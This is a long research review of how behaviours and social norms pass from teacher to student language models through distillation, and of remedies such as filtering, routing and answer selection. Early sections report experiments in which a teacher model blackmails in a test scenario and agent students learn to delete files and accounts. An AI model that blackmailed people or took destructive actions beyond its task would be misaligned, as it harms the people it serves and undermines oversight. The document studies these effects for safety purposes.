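For blackmail, Conmy's teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run of the scenario. Students trained from the Qwen base model did not pick this up, blackmailing in 0 to 1 percent of runs. So he switched the student to Nemotron 3 Super, a larger Nvidia model that had already been through chat training. He then either deleted the 844 of 20,000 prompts (about 4 percent) that seemed to involve role-play or had a Qwen chat model rewrite the answers.

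| What the student trained on | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| No answers from Gemma | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Gemma's answers, with role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Gemma's answers, with role-play prompts answered by Qwen | 8.7% |

Training on Gemma's answers raised the rate by 21.1 percentage points. Replacing its answers to the role-play prompts, which made up 4 percent of the data, with Qwen's reduced the increase to 4.0 points, removing about four-fifths of the effect. The difference between 25.8 and 26.2 percent is too small to interpret, because the rate varied from 21 to 31 percent between training runs on the same data.

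This supports Google DeepMind's finding well, since the teacher, the student and the replacement teacher were all different. However, both experiments drew their prompts from the Olmo corpus and used versions of the same blackmail scenario. In Conmy's work, almost all of the transfer appeared in a version where the agent's goal conflicts with its company's plans. He also couldn't establish why nothing transferred to the Qwen base model.

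### When the filter changes the mix of examples

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested filtering on AI agents, which act through software tools. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 short plans for tasks that require no deletion, such as generating a report. A filter removed every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 word patterns covering terms like "remove" and "wipe".

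The students then faced ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. When teacher and student were both Llama 3.1 8B, the student's first choice was destructive in 35.5 percent of trials, compared with 1.2 percent for the untouched model. A control student, whose teacher had trained on the same tasks with reversible actions in place of deletion, did so in 6.9 percent.

Dang and colleagues next had a language model check the remaining plans for any hint of deletion. The model removed 1 of 1,200, and the students' average rate afterwards was 41.8 percent. The increase is probably noise, because one student's rate rose from 8.8 to 27.8 percent after that plan was removed.

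Their filter may even have helped to pass on the habit. It deleted between 39 and 84 percent of the destructive teacher's plans, but less than 1 percent of the control teachers'. For some prompts, no plans were left. The mix of tasks in the filtered corpus therefore depended on the teacher's habit, even though each remaining plan was harmless. A reviewer who read the plans one at a time couldn't notice this. The changed mix can't be the whole explanation, however, because larger models also passed on the habit when the filter kept most of their data.

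Most of these pairs shared a base model or came from the same family, so subliminal learning may have contributed. The evidence for transfer to an unrelated model is weaker. Three Qwen students of the Llama teacher chose destruction first in 3.6, 35.4 and 37.4 percent of trials, compared with 16.2 percent for the original Qwen model.

### Filtering single words

A finer filter could remove individual tokens and keep the rest of each answer. *Imprinting* tested this on its corpus of correct science and mathematics answers, which contained nothing objectionable to delete. The paper tested students on scenarios in which an agent must give up some of its goal to avoid harming people. A Qwen student avoided the harm in 59 percent of scenarios when its teacher tended to avoid harm, and in 31 percent when its teacher tended to accept it.

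The researchers then excluded the divergence tokens, about 2 percent of the text, from the training loss. The gap between the students shrank from 28 points to 20 for Qwen, and from 23 to 10 for a student built on IBM's Granite. Excluding the same number of random positions didn't shrink the gap. The method removes part of the trait, but it requires a twin teacher, which a commercial model lacks. The excluded tokens were also ordinary words such as "how" and "rather", which a list of banned terms would not include.

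*A balloon effect* examines bans on what the teacher can write, applied while it is writing. When researchers banned all digits as a Qwen teacher with a preference for snails was continuing lists of numbers, it sometimes wrote "snail" instead. When they banned that word, it wrote fragments such as "snai", and when they banned words starting with "sna", it wrote "snoo" and "snip". The widest ban in the study reduced the preference passed to a student to about a quarter of its original strength, so even an incomplete ban can help.

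How well a ban works depends on how the teacher acquired the trait. When the researchers fine-tuned the teacher to love an animal, the trait was mostly a tendency to produce the first fragment of the animal's name, and banning that fragment stopped the trait from passing to the student. It isn't known whether a teacher's manners or cultural assumptions resemble this case.

### Can a reader tell which data to remove?

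Some data has effects that a careful reader wouldn't expect. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour on other subjects. It found 6,575 of them, covering eight behaviours. Machine learning researchers who read a selection of 64 datasets predicted a side effect correctly in 63 percent of trials, where guessing would give 50 percent. A leading language model was right in 86 percent of trials.

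The search favoured datasets with unexpected effects, so people would probably do better on a typical corpus. But the problem also occurs by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic later found that the dataset had made the model less honest. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model.

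Better predictions of which datasets cause faults could lead to better filters. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict if fine-tuning on a dataset would increase a particular fault, such as flattery or deception. Leading models did little better than chance when asked directly. The researchers then had a model rate how coherently and how broadly each dataset pushed towards misbehaviour, and combined these ratings with two base rates in a simple statistical model. Given one dataset that caused a fault and one that didn't, the combined model ranked the harmful one higher about 80 percent of the time.

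A classifier that used the ratings also found harmful examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had missed. Chen and colleagues used it to clean UltraChat, a popular corpus of conversations. Students trained on the cleaned data usually gave fewer misaligned answers on multiple-choice tests than students trained on the full corpus, but they did little better in open-ended conversations. The second result is more relevant here because norms matter mainly in open-ended conversation.

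### What filtering does remove

Filtering works best when a trait consists of words that a program can recognise. In his emotion experiment, Conmy checked whether the student acted distressed because it had learned to call itself Gemma and had picked up Gemma's reputation from the web. He deleted every answer containing "Google", "Gemma", "DeepMind" or one of three related names, then trained the student again. It no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it expressed as much negative emotion as before.

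The same deletion completely removed the student's use of the teacher's name but left its negative emotion intact. The name appears in a limited number of answers, always as one of a few words, and answers without it do little to teach the student to use it. The Qwen base model also tended to identify as Qwen, so the student had another name to use. Negative emotion isn't confined to a short list of words.

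Explicit slurs resemble names in this respect, and a toxicity classifier can find many insults that a word list would miss. *Fine-Tuning Fine Points* describes a method that selects a teacher's least toxic answers for training. When Mixtral-8x7B trained on answers selected this way from the weaker Llama 2 7B, its accuracy across seven benchmarks fell from 70.2 to 67.5 percent. With randomly chosen answers it fell to 65.6 percent, so selecting for low toxicity did not add to the loss.

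Refusals are also easy to find, because many open with one of a few stock phrases. Deleting them should make a student less likely to refuse, but doesn't show it what to say instead. Selecting data by content can change a student, as the Olmo experiment with the "safer" half of WildChat showed.

Filtering has also had some success with less visible faults. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites work by Xiao and Aranguri in which filtering real post-training datasets reduced misalignment. But the experiments by Google DeepMind and Conmy show that a developer can't assume filtering has worked without testing a student model.

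### From emotion and blackmail to manners and cultural defaults

Nobody appears to have compared deletion with replacement for a politeness convention or a cultural default, so any conclusion about these norms relies on analogy. Manners are closer to emotion than to blackmail, because manners and emotion both affect tone and can appear in answers on any subject. Blackmail is a rare act in an artificial scenario, and its link to role-play has no obvious counterpart in politeness. Still, a social norm may also depend on a different habit, which a filter for the norm wouldn't target.

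Filtering out manners can remove most of the training data, whether or not they still leak through what remains. Conmy's first emotion filter deleted 5 percent of the corpus, but if a teacher hedges in 70 percent of its answers, a filter for hedging would leave only 6,000 of 20,000 examples. These would probably include too many arithmetic problems and simple facts, which gave little reason to hedge, and too few answers about health or relationships. The student would have almost no examples of plain answers on the subjects where its teacher hedged most.

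Some cultural defaults have a name that a filter can search for. In the invented 95/4/1 corpus about wedding presents, filtering out answers that contain the word "registry" would leave 50 of 1,000 answers, all of which show another custom. Filtering out every answer about weddings would delete those 50 too. Removing a named default is therefore likely to work better than removing the whole topic.

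Even then, American details elsewhere in the corpus could make the student more likely to follow the default. Conmy mentions work by Blank and Bhatia suggesting that the filters in another experiment missed such associations, like those between London and rain or fish and chips. Other defaults have no word to search for, as in the stories that Rettberg and Wigers collected, where the default was the plot. A filter strict enough to catch that plot would delete most of the stories.

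## What can be done besides filtering?

Filtering removes some of a teacher's answers, but the student still learns from the rest. Developers can also choose a different teacher, use several teachers, select among a teacher's possible answers, or add text that teaches another norm. Most studies of these methods measured skill, style or survey answers, so the methods' drawbacks are clearer than their effects on a student's manners or cultural defaults.

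### Choosing the teacher

Developers often use the largest model available as the teacher. In *Polyglot Teachers*, Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026) tested whether this is wise for languages other than English. They had ten teachers each write about 10,500 training examples in each of six languages, repeated the process three times, and trained 240 students in all. A teacher's score combined the quality of its text, such as its fluency and variety, with its students' gains in mathematics, chat and cultural knowledge.

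Gemma 3 27B had the highest average score (0.726) and Gemma 3 4B scored 0.469, while Llama 3.1 70B, though much larger than both, came ninth (0.140). Neither a teacher's size nor its own benchmark results significantly predicted its score, although a modest relationship could easily have gone undetected with only ten teachers. A likely reason is that a large model can be excellent in English and still write poor Arabic, and the student learns from the Arabic text. The properties of that text predicted student performance fairly well, explaining about two-thirds of the variation in a held-out test.

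The best teacher also depended on the language. GPT-4o mini ranked first for German and eighth for Arabic.

The study's "culture" test is Global-MMLU Lite, a set of knowledge questions that native speakers adapted from English. It measures a student's knowledge of a culture, but not the norms the student follows when the prompt names no culture. A student could answer a question about Japanese weddings correctly and still suggest a gift registry to a user in Osaka. A developer therefore can't use the ranking to identify the teacher with the most suitable norms.

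One of the study's recommendations may conflict with that aim. When the best teacher is unknown, Miranda and colleagues suggest choosing one from the student's own model family, because such teachers ranked in the top two for three of four base models. But the subliminal learning experiments showed that hidden traits pass most strongly between closely related models. Nobody seems to have measured whether the gain in skill outweighs that risk.

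A developer could choose a teacher for its norms by giving each candidate the same few hundred open-ended prompts and comparing the answers. This takes few resources, but students don't always end up with their teachers' norms, so the developer should also train a small student on data from each leading candidate.

### Using several teachers

If no teacher is best at everything, a developer can send each prompt to the most suitable one. Odumakinde, D’souza and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Arbitration*, compared three ways of doing this for 70,000 prompts in seven languages:

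- *Fixed routing* assigns each language to a teacher already known to be good at it.
- *Reward-based routing* has every teacher answer every prompt, and a reward model picks the best answer. With nine teachers, this means generating nine answers for every one used.
- *Learned routing* trains a small model to predict, from the prompt alone, which teacher's answer would score highest. Only that teacher then answers.

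A GPT-4 judge compared students trained using each routing method with a student trained on answers from randomly assigned teachers. It preferred the reward-based student in 56 percent of comparisons and the random one in 26 percent. Fixed routing beat random assignment by 53 to 30 percent, and learned routing did so by 46 to 33. Reward-based routing also beat the best single teacher, Gemma 2, by 49 to 39. The judge assessed the general quality of answers, and the study didn't test social norms.

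Simple arithmetic shows what mixing teachers should do to a norm. If teacher i writes a share wᵢ of the corpus and expresses the norm in a fraction tᵢ of its answers, the norm's rate in the corpus is

r = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + w₃t₃ + …

Mixing data from several teachers dilutes a habit that only one teacher has, but it does almost nothing about a default they all share. If three teachers each write a third of the corpus and hedge in 70, 30 and 20 percent of their answers, 40 percent of the answers in the corpus are hedged. If the same teachers assume a gift registry in 95, 94 and 93 percent of their answers about wedding presents, that assumption appears in 94 percent of the corpus's answers on the subject.

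However, a student may not follow the average, as Google DeepMind's blackmail results showed. Its style can also differ from the average. Odumakinde and colleagues found that the student of randomly assigned teachers wrote answers of ordinary length but used a less varied vocabulary than any of the three single-teacher students.

Routing can also give a student different teachers in different languages. The reward model chose Llama 3's answers for 60 percent of the English prompts, Aya 23's for 53 percent of the Arabic ones, and the Chinese model Qwen2's for 31 percent of the Chinese ones. A student could learn different manners in English and Arabic. It might also pick up political censorship only in Chinese, because a reward model that scores answers on fluency and helpfulness won't necessarily reject a censored one.

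In Conmy's experiment, replacing a teacher's answers on selected prompts removed most of the blackmail. This is effectively fixed routing by subject instead of language. It may be the most useful form of routing for social norms if the developer knows which subjects matter and has a teacher that handles them better.

### Keeping the best of several answers

*LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024) introduced the terms *passive inheritance* and *active inheritance*. Passive inheritance means the changes in a student trained on a teacher's text that nobody has selected for any particular trait. Active inheritance means choosing the text to give the student a trait.

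To study the passive kind, the researchers had LLaMa2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B answer Alpaca's 52,000 prompts, then trained three models on each set of answers. The prompts were neutral, but the students changed considerably:

- Toxicity rose by at least 8 percent in five of the six students.
- One measure of bias about disability rose from 7.7 to 13.9 percent in a LLaMa2-13B student of LLaMa2-7B.
- Average answer length more than doubled in some students, while readability changed by only about 8 percent.

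Some of this isn't inheritance as defined here, because it would have happened with any teacher. Answers became much longer both when LLaMa2-7B learned from Mixtral and when Mixtral learned from LLaMa2-7B, so the two models can't simply have been moving towards their teachers' answer lengths. Students' social bias sometimes fell even though the teacher's was higher. The choice of teacher still mattered, since Mixtral's toxicity score rose by 33 percent after training on LLaMa2-7B's answers and by 9 percent after training on its own.

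The active method is simple. For each prompt x, the developer collects several answers, scores each with a function f, and trains the student only on

y* = the answer y with the highest f(x, y)

or the lowest, if the aim is to reduce something. The answers can come from one model or several. The table shows the results for toxicity, measured by the worst replies a model gives. "Random" means that the student trained on an answer picked at random from the same pool.

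| Student | Source of the answers | Before | Random | Least toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B | One model | 71.7 | 68.1 | 50.7 |
| LLaMa2-7B | Five models | 71.7 | 70.5 | 42.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | One model | 65.2 | 70.3 | 43.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Five models | 65.2 | 72.6 | 42.5 |

Selection cut toxicity by 21 to 29 points. Training on random answers from five models, the closest test here of plain mixing, barely helped LLaMa2-7B and made Mixtral worse. However, the training and test prompts came from the same collection, so selection might help less on other prompts. Selection also didn't work equally well for every trait. After training on answers selected for length from five models, LLaMa2-7B wrote slightly shorter answers than it did after training on random ones.

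Unlike filtering, selection keeps an answer to every prompt, so it doesn't strip the corpus of whole subjects. But it can only choose from what the teachers write. If a teacher assumes a registry in 95 percent of its answers, ten independent attempts have a 40 percent chance of including one that doesn't:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

With 25 attempts the chance is 72 percent, but generating them costs 25 times as much as generating one answer. If the teacher mentions another custom only once in 1,000 answers, ten attempts have about a 1 percent chance of producing it. Asking for the custom in the prompt or using another teacher would then be cheaper.

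The scoring function also has to detect the right norm, which a general politeness classifier largely failed to do for taarof. Because the chosen answers keep the teacher's other habits, selection might not stop a norm from passing to the student through answers that no classifier would flag. Shimabucoro and colleagues warn that deliberately changing one measured trait can also change traits that nobody is monitoring.

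Reward-based routing later applied the same idea to overall quality. Developers can also steer the teacher before it writes. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) describes choosing the examples a teacher works from based on the student's current state. Students learned more from the same amount of data, and the teacher's output partly reflected the chosen examples' properties. A developer might therefore get more varied wedding customs in the teacher's output by starting from examples of more varied weddings, though the paper's conclusions are about efficient learning, not norms.

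### Writing a norm in on purpose

A developer can also train a student on documents that present a chosen value as normal. Tice and colleagues did this with stories of well-behaved AI systems. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried it with compassion for animals, which ordinary safety training rarely covers.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote about 2,500 documents from a template that varied the institution, field and type of document. The documents described AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest as naturally developing empathy for non-human beings, and presented concern for welfare as part of competent work, without ever telling the reader to care about animals. Appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective, but they could also lead a student to learn the template's claims about research findings as facts.

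The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the documents and another on questions and compassionate answers about animals. They then fine-tuned both on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. The ANIMA test has 26 questions, and a judge model checks, among other things, whether each answer suggests less harmful options.

| Unrelated examples used afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
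|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' lead shrank from 36 points to less than 1. Much of the initial lead may have come from the amount of data, since the student trained on documents had seen about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The second student's later gain is odd because none of its further training concerned animals. ANIMA scores probably reflect general skill at answering questions as well as compassion, so the final results are hard to interpret.

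Some of the effect may have lasted. After ordinary fine-tuning, the animal-trained student still showed more compassion towards people than a control student trained on documents about urban density. The paper is inconsistent about whether the gains last. Its list of contributions describes gains that survive later fine-tuning, but its abstract says that the advantage disappears.

The choice of teacher mattered even though the template dictated the value. Students scored 46.7 percent when trained on documents written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 38.4 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3 percent with Grok-4-Fast. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was also the judge, and judge models tend to favour students trained on their own text, so some of its lead could be bias. Each condition in this comparison may also have had only one training run.

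In another experiment, documents that linked compassion to AI assistants worked better than documents about animal welfare alone. This fits persona inference, since the link gave the student more evidence that compassion was part of the character it was learning to play.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that the effects Tice and colleagues found survived later training better. They suggest that the order of training may explain this, because Tice and colleagues added their documents before the model had become an assistant. Other evidence is mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites one study in which the effects of value-teaching documents persisted through reinforcement learning and another in which they tended to disappear during reasoning training. Developers who use this method should therefore test for the value after the last stage of training, and may have to teach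 it again.

### Fine-tuning toward a target culture

Training on survey answers is one way to avoid a teacher's cultural defaults, because the answers come from people. In *Aligned but Flattened*, researchers fine-tuned six models on World Values Survey responses from 14 countries. Each model then answered survey questions in the role of other respondents, based on their country, age, sex, education and other traits.

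After fine-tuning, the models' answers were closer to those of the people they were imitating, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but they were also much more alike. The study's diversity score, which measures how much answers differ between people (real or imitated) from different countries, was 37.9 for the human respondents. The models all scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and below 11 afterwards. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54 percent of the human respondents chose "trust somewhat", while nearly every fine-tuned model always chose "do not trust very much".

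Better average agreement can come with less diversity because the score rewards a model for giving the commonest answer. With the invented 60/25/15 split of wedding customs, a model that always says "registry" matches a randomly chosen person 60 percent of the time. A model that gives each answer in the right proportion matches less often:

0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² ≈ 0.45

The second model represents the population perfectly but gets the lower score. A developer choosing by score would pick the first model, which leaves out 40 percent of people.

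After fine-tuning, a model's agreement falls more for some people than for others. For one Nigerian persona, a Qwen model's agreement fell from 51.5 to 37.6. Leaving American and Australian respondents out of the training data didn't prevent the loss of diversity, and the study offers no tested remedy. Dierking and colleagues address the problem more directly with an experimental penalty for departing from a chosen mix of perspectives.

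*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* found that training a model to represent one country better can make it represent another worse. The researchers fine-tuned Bielik, a Polish model, on survey answers from the five demographic groups it represented worst, all of them American. Training used 1,180 examples and took less than 15 minutes on one GPU. Misfit, the distance between the model's distribution of answers and a group's, fell by an average of 16.8 percent for those five groups. It also fell by 10.4 percent for Slovak groups, but rose by 50.2 percent for Chinese ones.

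This seems to have happened because Bielik learned to give higher answers to everyone. The test question asked how important God is in a person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. Higher answers suited the Americans and Slovaks but not the Chinese respondents, about half of whom chose 1. Gains and losses partly cancelled out across the non-target groups, so the average change wasn't statistically significant, and a developer who checked only the average would have missed the harm.

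The same procedure failed for Qwen3-4B. Training it on answers from five Chinese groups increased its misfit for four of them. The study can't separate the effects of model size, earlier training and the data. It also tested only one question, and it trained on only each group's most common answer to each training question, which left out disagreement within the groups.

Separate versions of a model for different cultures would avoid some of these trade-offs. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes OpinionGPT, which lets the user choose among eleven add-ons that each represent one demographic perspective. This approach works only when it is clear which perspective to use.

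### Who decides which norms replace the inherited ones?

A student model will have some social norms even if its teacher's are removed. For example, a message declining a wedding invitation has to be either warm or cool, and it has to either give a reason or omit one. The model could ask which country the user lives in, but that also follows a norm, that asking is more polite than guessing. Refusing to discuss immigration is a norm too, and a balanced answer depends on someone's judgment about which positions deserve inclusion. If every example is deleted from the student's training data, its norms will come from pretraining instead.

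One option is to let the people affected supply the norms. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined what that would require. The researchers had more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore rank the values at stake in realistic situations and write their own answers, covering over 6,000 questions.

The results suggest that a developer can't simply look up a culture's values and train on them. Differences between demographic groups within a culture were similar in size to differences between cultures. People's own values also differed from what they thought their community expected, so a developer has to decide which of the two to use. Models imitating these communities were closer to the perceived expectations than to people's own values, and closer to adults under 45 than to older adults. Asking a teacher model to imitate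 a community would therefore bring back some of the original problem.

Survey answers are also a weak guide to what people value in particular situations. Participants' questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values they would put first in about 53 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On average, participants ranked conformity above self-direction in questions about law and justice, but well below it in questions about personal life choices. A model tuned to match a country's answers to the World Values Survey could still give advice that people there would find strange.

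Ordinary preference ratings don't solve this either. Yao and colleagues analysed the reasons people gave for preferring one answer to another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4 percent mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness. Such ratings therefore mostly reflect things other than people's views on social norms.

GPT-5.2 helped screen the questions in their dataset before participants saw them, partly by checking whether models playing different cultures gave different answers. Participants could reject a question, but they might never have seen some questions that would reveal cultural differences, because the models' answers to them didn't vary.

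Even perfect data on what a community values wouldn't settle what a model should do. A majority may hold a norm that harms a minority, and a developer who faithfully reproduces that norm is still responsible for doing so. Letting each user decide respects individual differences, but many answers affect someone else, such as the colleague who receives the wedding message. Someone must also set the default for users who state no preference. If the student's developer doesn't, the teacher's developer has in effect set it already, probably with other users in mind.

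Brazilek and Tidmarsh, who themselves chose compassion for animals, call for developers to disclose such interventions and for a wider range of people to help choose the values models are taught. Disclosure is easier, as the published recipe for Olmo 3 shows.

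## Do inherited norms grow stronger over generations of models?

A student model can become a teacher, as Olmo 3 did in Tice and colleagues' pretraining experiment. If each generation trains on text from the one before, a slight tendency in one model might become a firm rule ten models later, or it might fade.

Three processes affect whether an inherited norm grows stronger. *Copying* makes the student follow the norm about as often as the training text does. *Drift* moves the norm towards the student's existing tendencies. *Sharpening* makes the most common choice even more common, because developers usually sample text at settings that favour likely words. All three can happen at once, but they need different remedies.

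### Copying

A norm usually weakens over generations unless each student copies it perfectly. If a teacher leads the control student by 50 points and the transfer fraction is 0.6 in every generation, the lead shrinks to 30 points, then 18, then 11. The norm would grow only if the fraction were above 1, as it was for blackmail in Google DeepMind's experiment, but most measured fractions are below 1.

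Copying from a limited sample also adds noise. This noise can make a custom more or less common, but if a custom happens to drop out of one generation's text, the next generation can't learn it from that text. When a learner matches its sample, the variety in a choice shrinks by about 1/N per generation, where N is the number of examples. That is 1 percent for 100 examples and almost nothing for a million, so in a large corpus noise mainly puts customs that are already rare at risk.

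The loss of rare content is one form of *model collapse*, the degradation of models that train repeatedly on model-written text. In severe cases, the text becomes repetitive or incoherent. The term is used loosely, and *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a catalogue of eight definitions. The milder loss of rare content matters more for social norms, because a model can stay fluent while losing a rare custom such as bringing food to a wedding.

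### Drift towards the learner's own bias

Psychologists studied chains of learners long before language models existed. In *iterated learning*, one person learns something from examples and then produces the examples for the next person. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) traces the method to Frederic Bartlett, who was using it by 1932 to expose people's hidden biases.

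Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved the central theorem in 2007. It describes a chain of learners, each taught by the one before, who start with a *prior* (their expectations before seeing any examples) and update it by the rules of probability. As the chain lengthens, the learners' beliefs come to match the prior, whatever the first teacher taught. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kalish and others found that human learners converged on the same simple upward-sloping relationship within one to four generations, whatever relationship the chain began with.

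A small example shows how fast this can go. Suppose the norm is apologising when declining an invitation, and people do it half the time. The learner's prior has a mean of 0.9 and a weight of 20, as if it had already seen 20 refusals, 18 of them with an apology. It then sees 80 examples in which a share p contain an apology. Its new estimate is

p′ = (20 × 0.9 + 80p) / 100 = 0.18 + 0.8p

The gap to 0.9 therefore shrinks by 20% in each generation. Starting from 0.5, the rate of apologies rises to 0.58 after one generation, 0.77 after five and 0.86 after ten. These are averages, and the rates in any single chain will vary around them.

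If half the examples always come from people, who still apologise half the time, the formula becomes

p′ = 0.18 + 0.8 × (0.25 + 0.5p) = 0.38 + 0.4p

which settles at 0.38/0.6, or about 0.63. Human text at a constant share halts the drift well short of 0.9, but doesn't bring the norm back to 0.5.

Drift strengthens an inherited norm only if the student model is already biased towards it. If the first teacher apologised in every refusal, the same arithmetic would bring the rate of apology down towards 0.9. After enough generations, the models' norms would depend mostly on the base model's existing biases and very little on the first teacher.

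The example also assumes that every learner starts from the same prior, as when a developer trains each generation from the same base model. If each learner instead started from its predecessor's beliefs, the average would stay at 0.58, because text that matches a learner's expectations does not change them.

Neural networks can behave like this too. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with 300 generations of ten small networks each. The networks learned quantity words such as "at least three", which stay true as the number grows, more easily than words such as "an even number of". Chains of generations that started with random meanings ended up with the easier kind of word.

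In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren and colleagues (2024) used the Bayesian theory to predict how subtle biases grow when language models learn from one another. Their experiments with several models supported the predictions, but those models learned from examples in their prompts. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters instead, and when that resembles Bayesian updating is an open question. Guo and colleagues call the link a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence. The factor of 0.8 is best read as an illustration, since nobody has measured the weight of a real model's prior about apologies.

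### Sharpening by sampling

Sampling at a temperature below 1 made the commonest wedding custom more common in a single round. Over generations the effect compounds. Treat the norm as one choice between two options, sampled at temperature 0.8, and assume that each student exactly learns the split in its training text. Each round then raises the odds to the power 1/0.8, or 1.25:

odds after n generations = (starting odds)^(1.25ⁿ)

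A 60 percent preference (odds of 1.5) becomes 62 percent after one generation, 78 percent after five and 98 percent after ten. Most of the change comes after the second generation, so an experiment that stopped there might easily miss it.

Developers often add *nucleus sampling*, which discards the least likely options once the others cover, say, 95 percent of the probability. In this example the majority option passes 95 percent in the ninth generation, so the minority option would then disappear from the text.

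Sharpening can happen even if the learner has no bias of its own. A bare majority is enough, so sharpening can strengthen a lean that came entirely from the first teacher. Sampling at temperature 1 without a cut-off would prevent sharpening but not drift, so the two are easy to distinguish in principle. However, a real norm is expressed over many words, and temperature acts on each word separately, so the effect on whole answers could be stronger or weaker than in the example.

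### Political slant in GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, tested whether political slant grows over generations, and whether it does so only as part of model collapse. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American political news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote continuations of the articles in blocks of 64 tokens, which became the training data for the next round, for ten rounds in all. A classifier labelled each synthetic article's slant.

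Before fine-tuning, 46.8 percent of GPT-2's articles already leaned right and only about 5 percent leaned left. Training on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7 percent. It then rose to 67.6 percent in generation 6 and levelled off. Centrist articles stayed at around 35 percent, so nearly all of the growth came from a decline in left-leaning articles. In continuations of one article about immigration, "undocumented immigrants" became "illegal immigrants" as early as generation 0.

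The text deteriorated at the same time. Generation 0 already repeated whole sentences many times, and by generation 10 most articles were incoherent. The classifier was trained on real journalism, so its labels for such text may be unreliable. It gave one repetitive article a 99.6 percent probability of being centrist, although the researchers judged that the text had moved to the right. The main experiment also always chose the most likely next token, which is the most extreme form of sharpening. In the first version of the study, two other sampling methods also produced a strong rightward shift after generation 2, so the direction of the shift doesn't depend on that choice.

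Wang and colleagues give three reasons to think that slant and collapse are separate problems. The first version of their paper describes a simulation in which a statistical model repeatedly fits a curve to its own output, giving more weight to data that is likely under a biased starting curve. The estimates move towards the biased curve even with no sampling error. Without the weights, they don't move. The simulation shows that drift can happen without collapse, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 works this way.

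They also looked for neurons whose weights changed along with the text's slant or quality. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 changed with slant and 1,033 with quality, including 389 that changed with both. If the two groups were unrelated, about 364 neurons would be in both by chance. The observed overlap is close to that, which fits separate mechanisms for slant and quality, though correlations can't show what any neuron does.

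The researchers also tested a remedy, which was to put 10 percent of the human articles back into each round. Quality held up, and the right-leaning share was only 41.9 percent at generation 10. When they repeated the experiment with centrist articles only, quality held up again, but the share of centrist output rose from 72.9 to 88.2 percent. In the version published in December 2025, they therefore conclude that bias can keep growing even when developers control collapse. In the first version's abstract, they had said that the remedy worked against both.

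The centrist experiment is weaker support than it looks, because all of its human articles were centrist. The rise from 72.9 to 88.2 percent therefore moved the model towards its human data. Restoring human text to the training data pulls a model towards the slant of that text, so it will seem to reduce bias if the text is balanced and to amplify bias if it isn't.

### Gender gaps in biographies

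Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied a cultural default, the expectation that some jobs belong to men and others to women. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions, and then on biographies it wrote itself. In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography. In another, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three human ones.

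To measure its default, the model read real biographies and chose between two professions for each, such as nurse and physician. The gap is the root mean square, across professions, of the difference between its accuracy on men and on women in the same profession. In some chains, each round of training continued from the latest model, while in others it restarted from the same original model.

| Training after the first round | Start | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 |
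|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model, human openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Latest model, whole biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Same starting model, human openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Same starting model, whole biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| More rounds on human text only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |

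The last row shows that the gap didn't grow with more training on human text, so the synthetic biographies must be responsible for much of the rise in the other rows. Three of the four synthetic chains ended with gaps about 5 to 6 points above the start. The other chain peaked in generation 2 and then fell back as the model became worse at identifying professions in general.

It is less clear whether the norms keep growing stronger over generations. In the chain that returned to the same starting model and used human openings, almost all of the increase came in generation 1, which looks like inheritance that happened once, followed by noise. The paper gives one value per generation for each chain, and these values often change by 3 or 4 points between neighbouring generations, so only the larger trends mean much.

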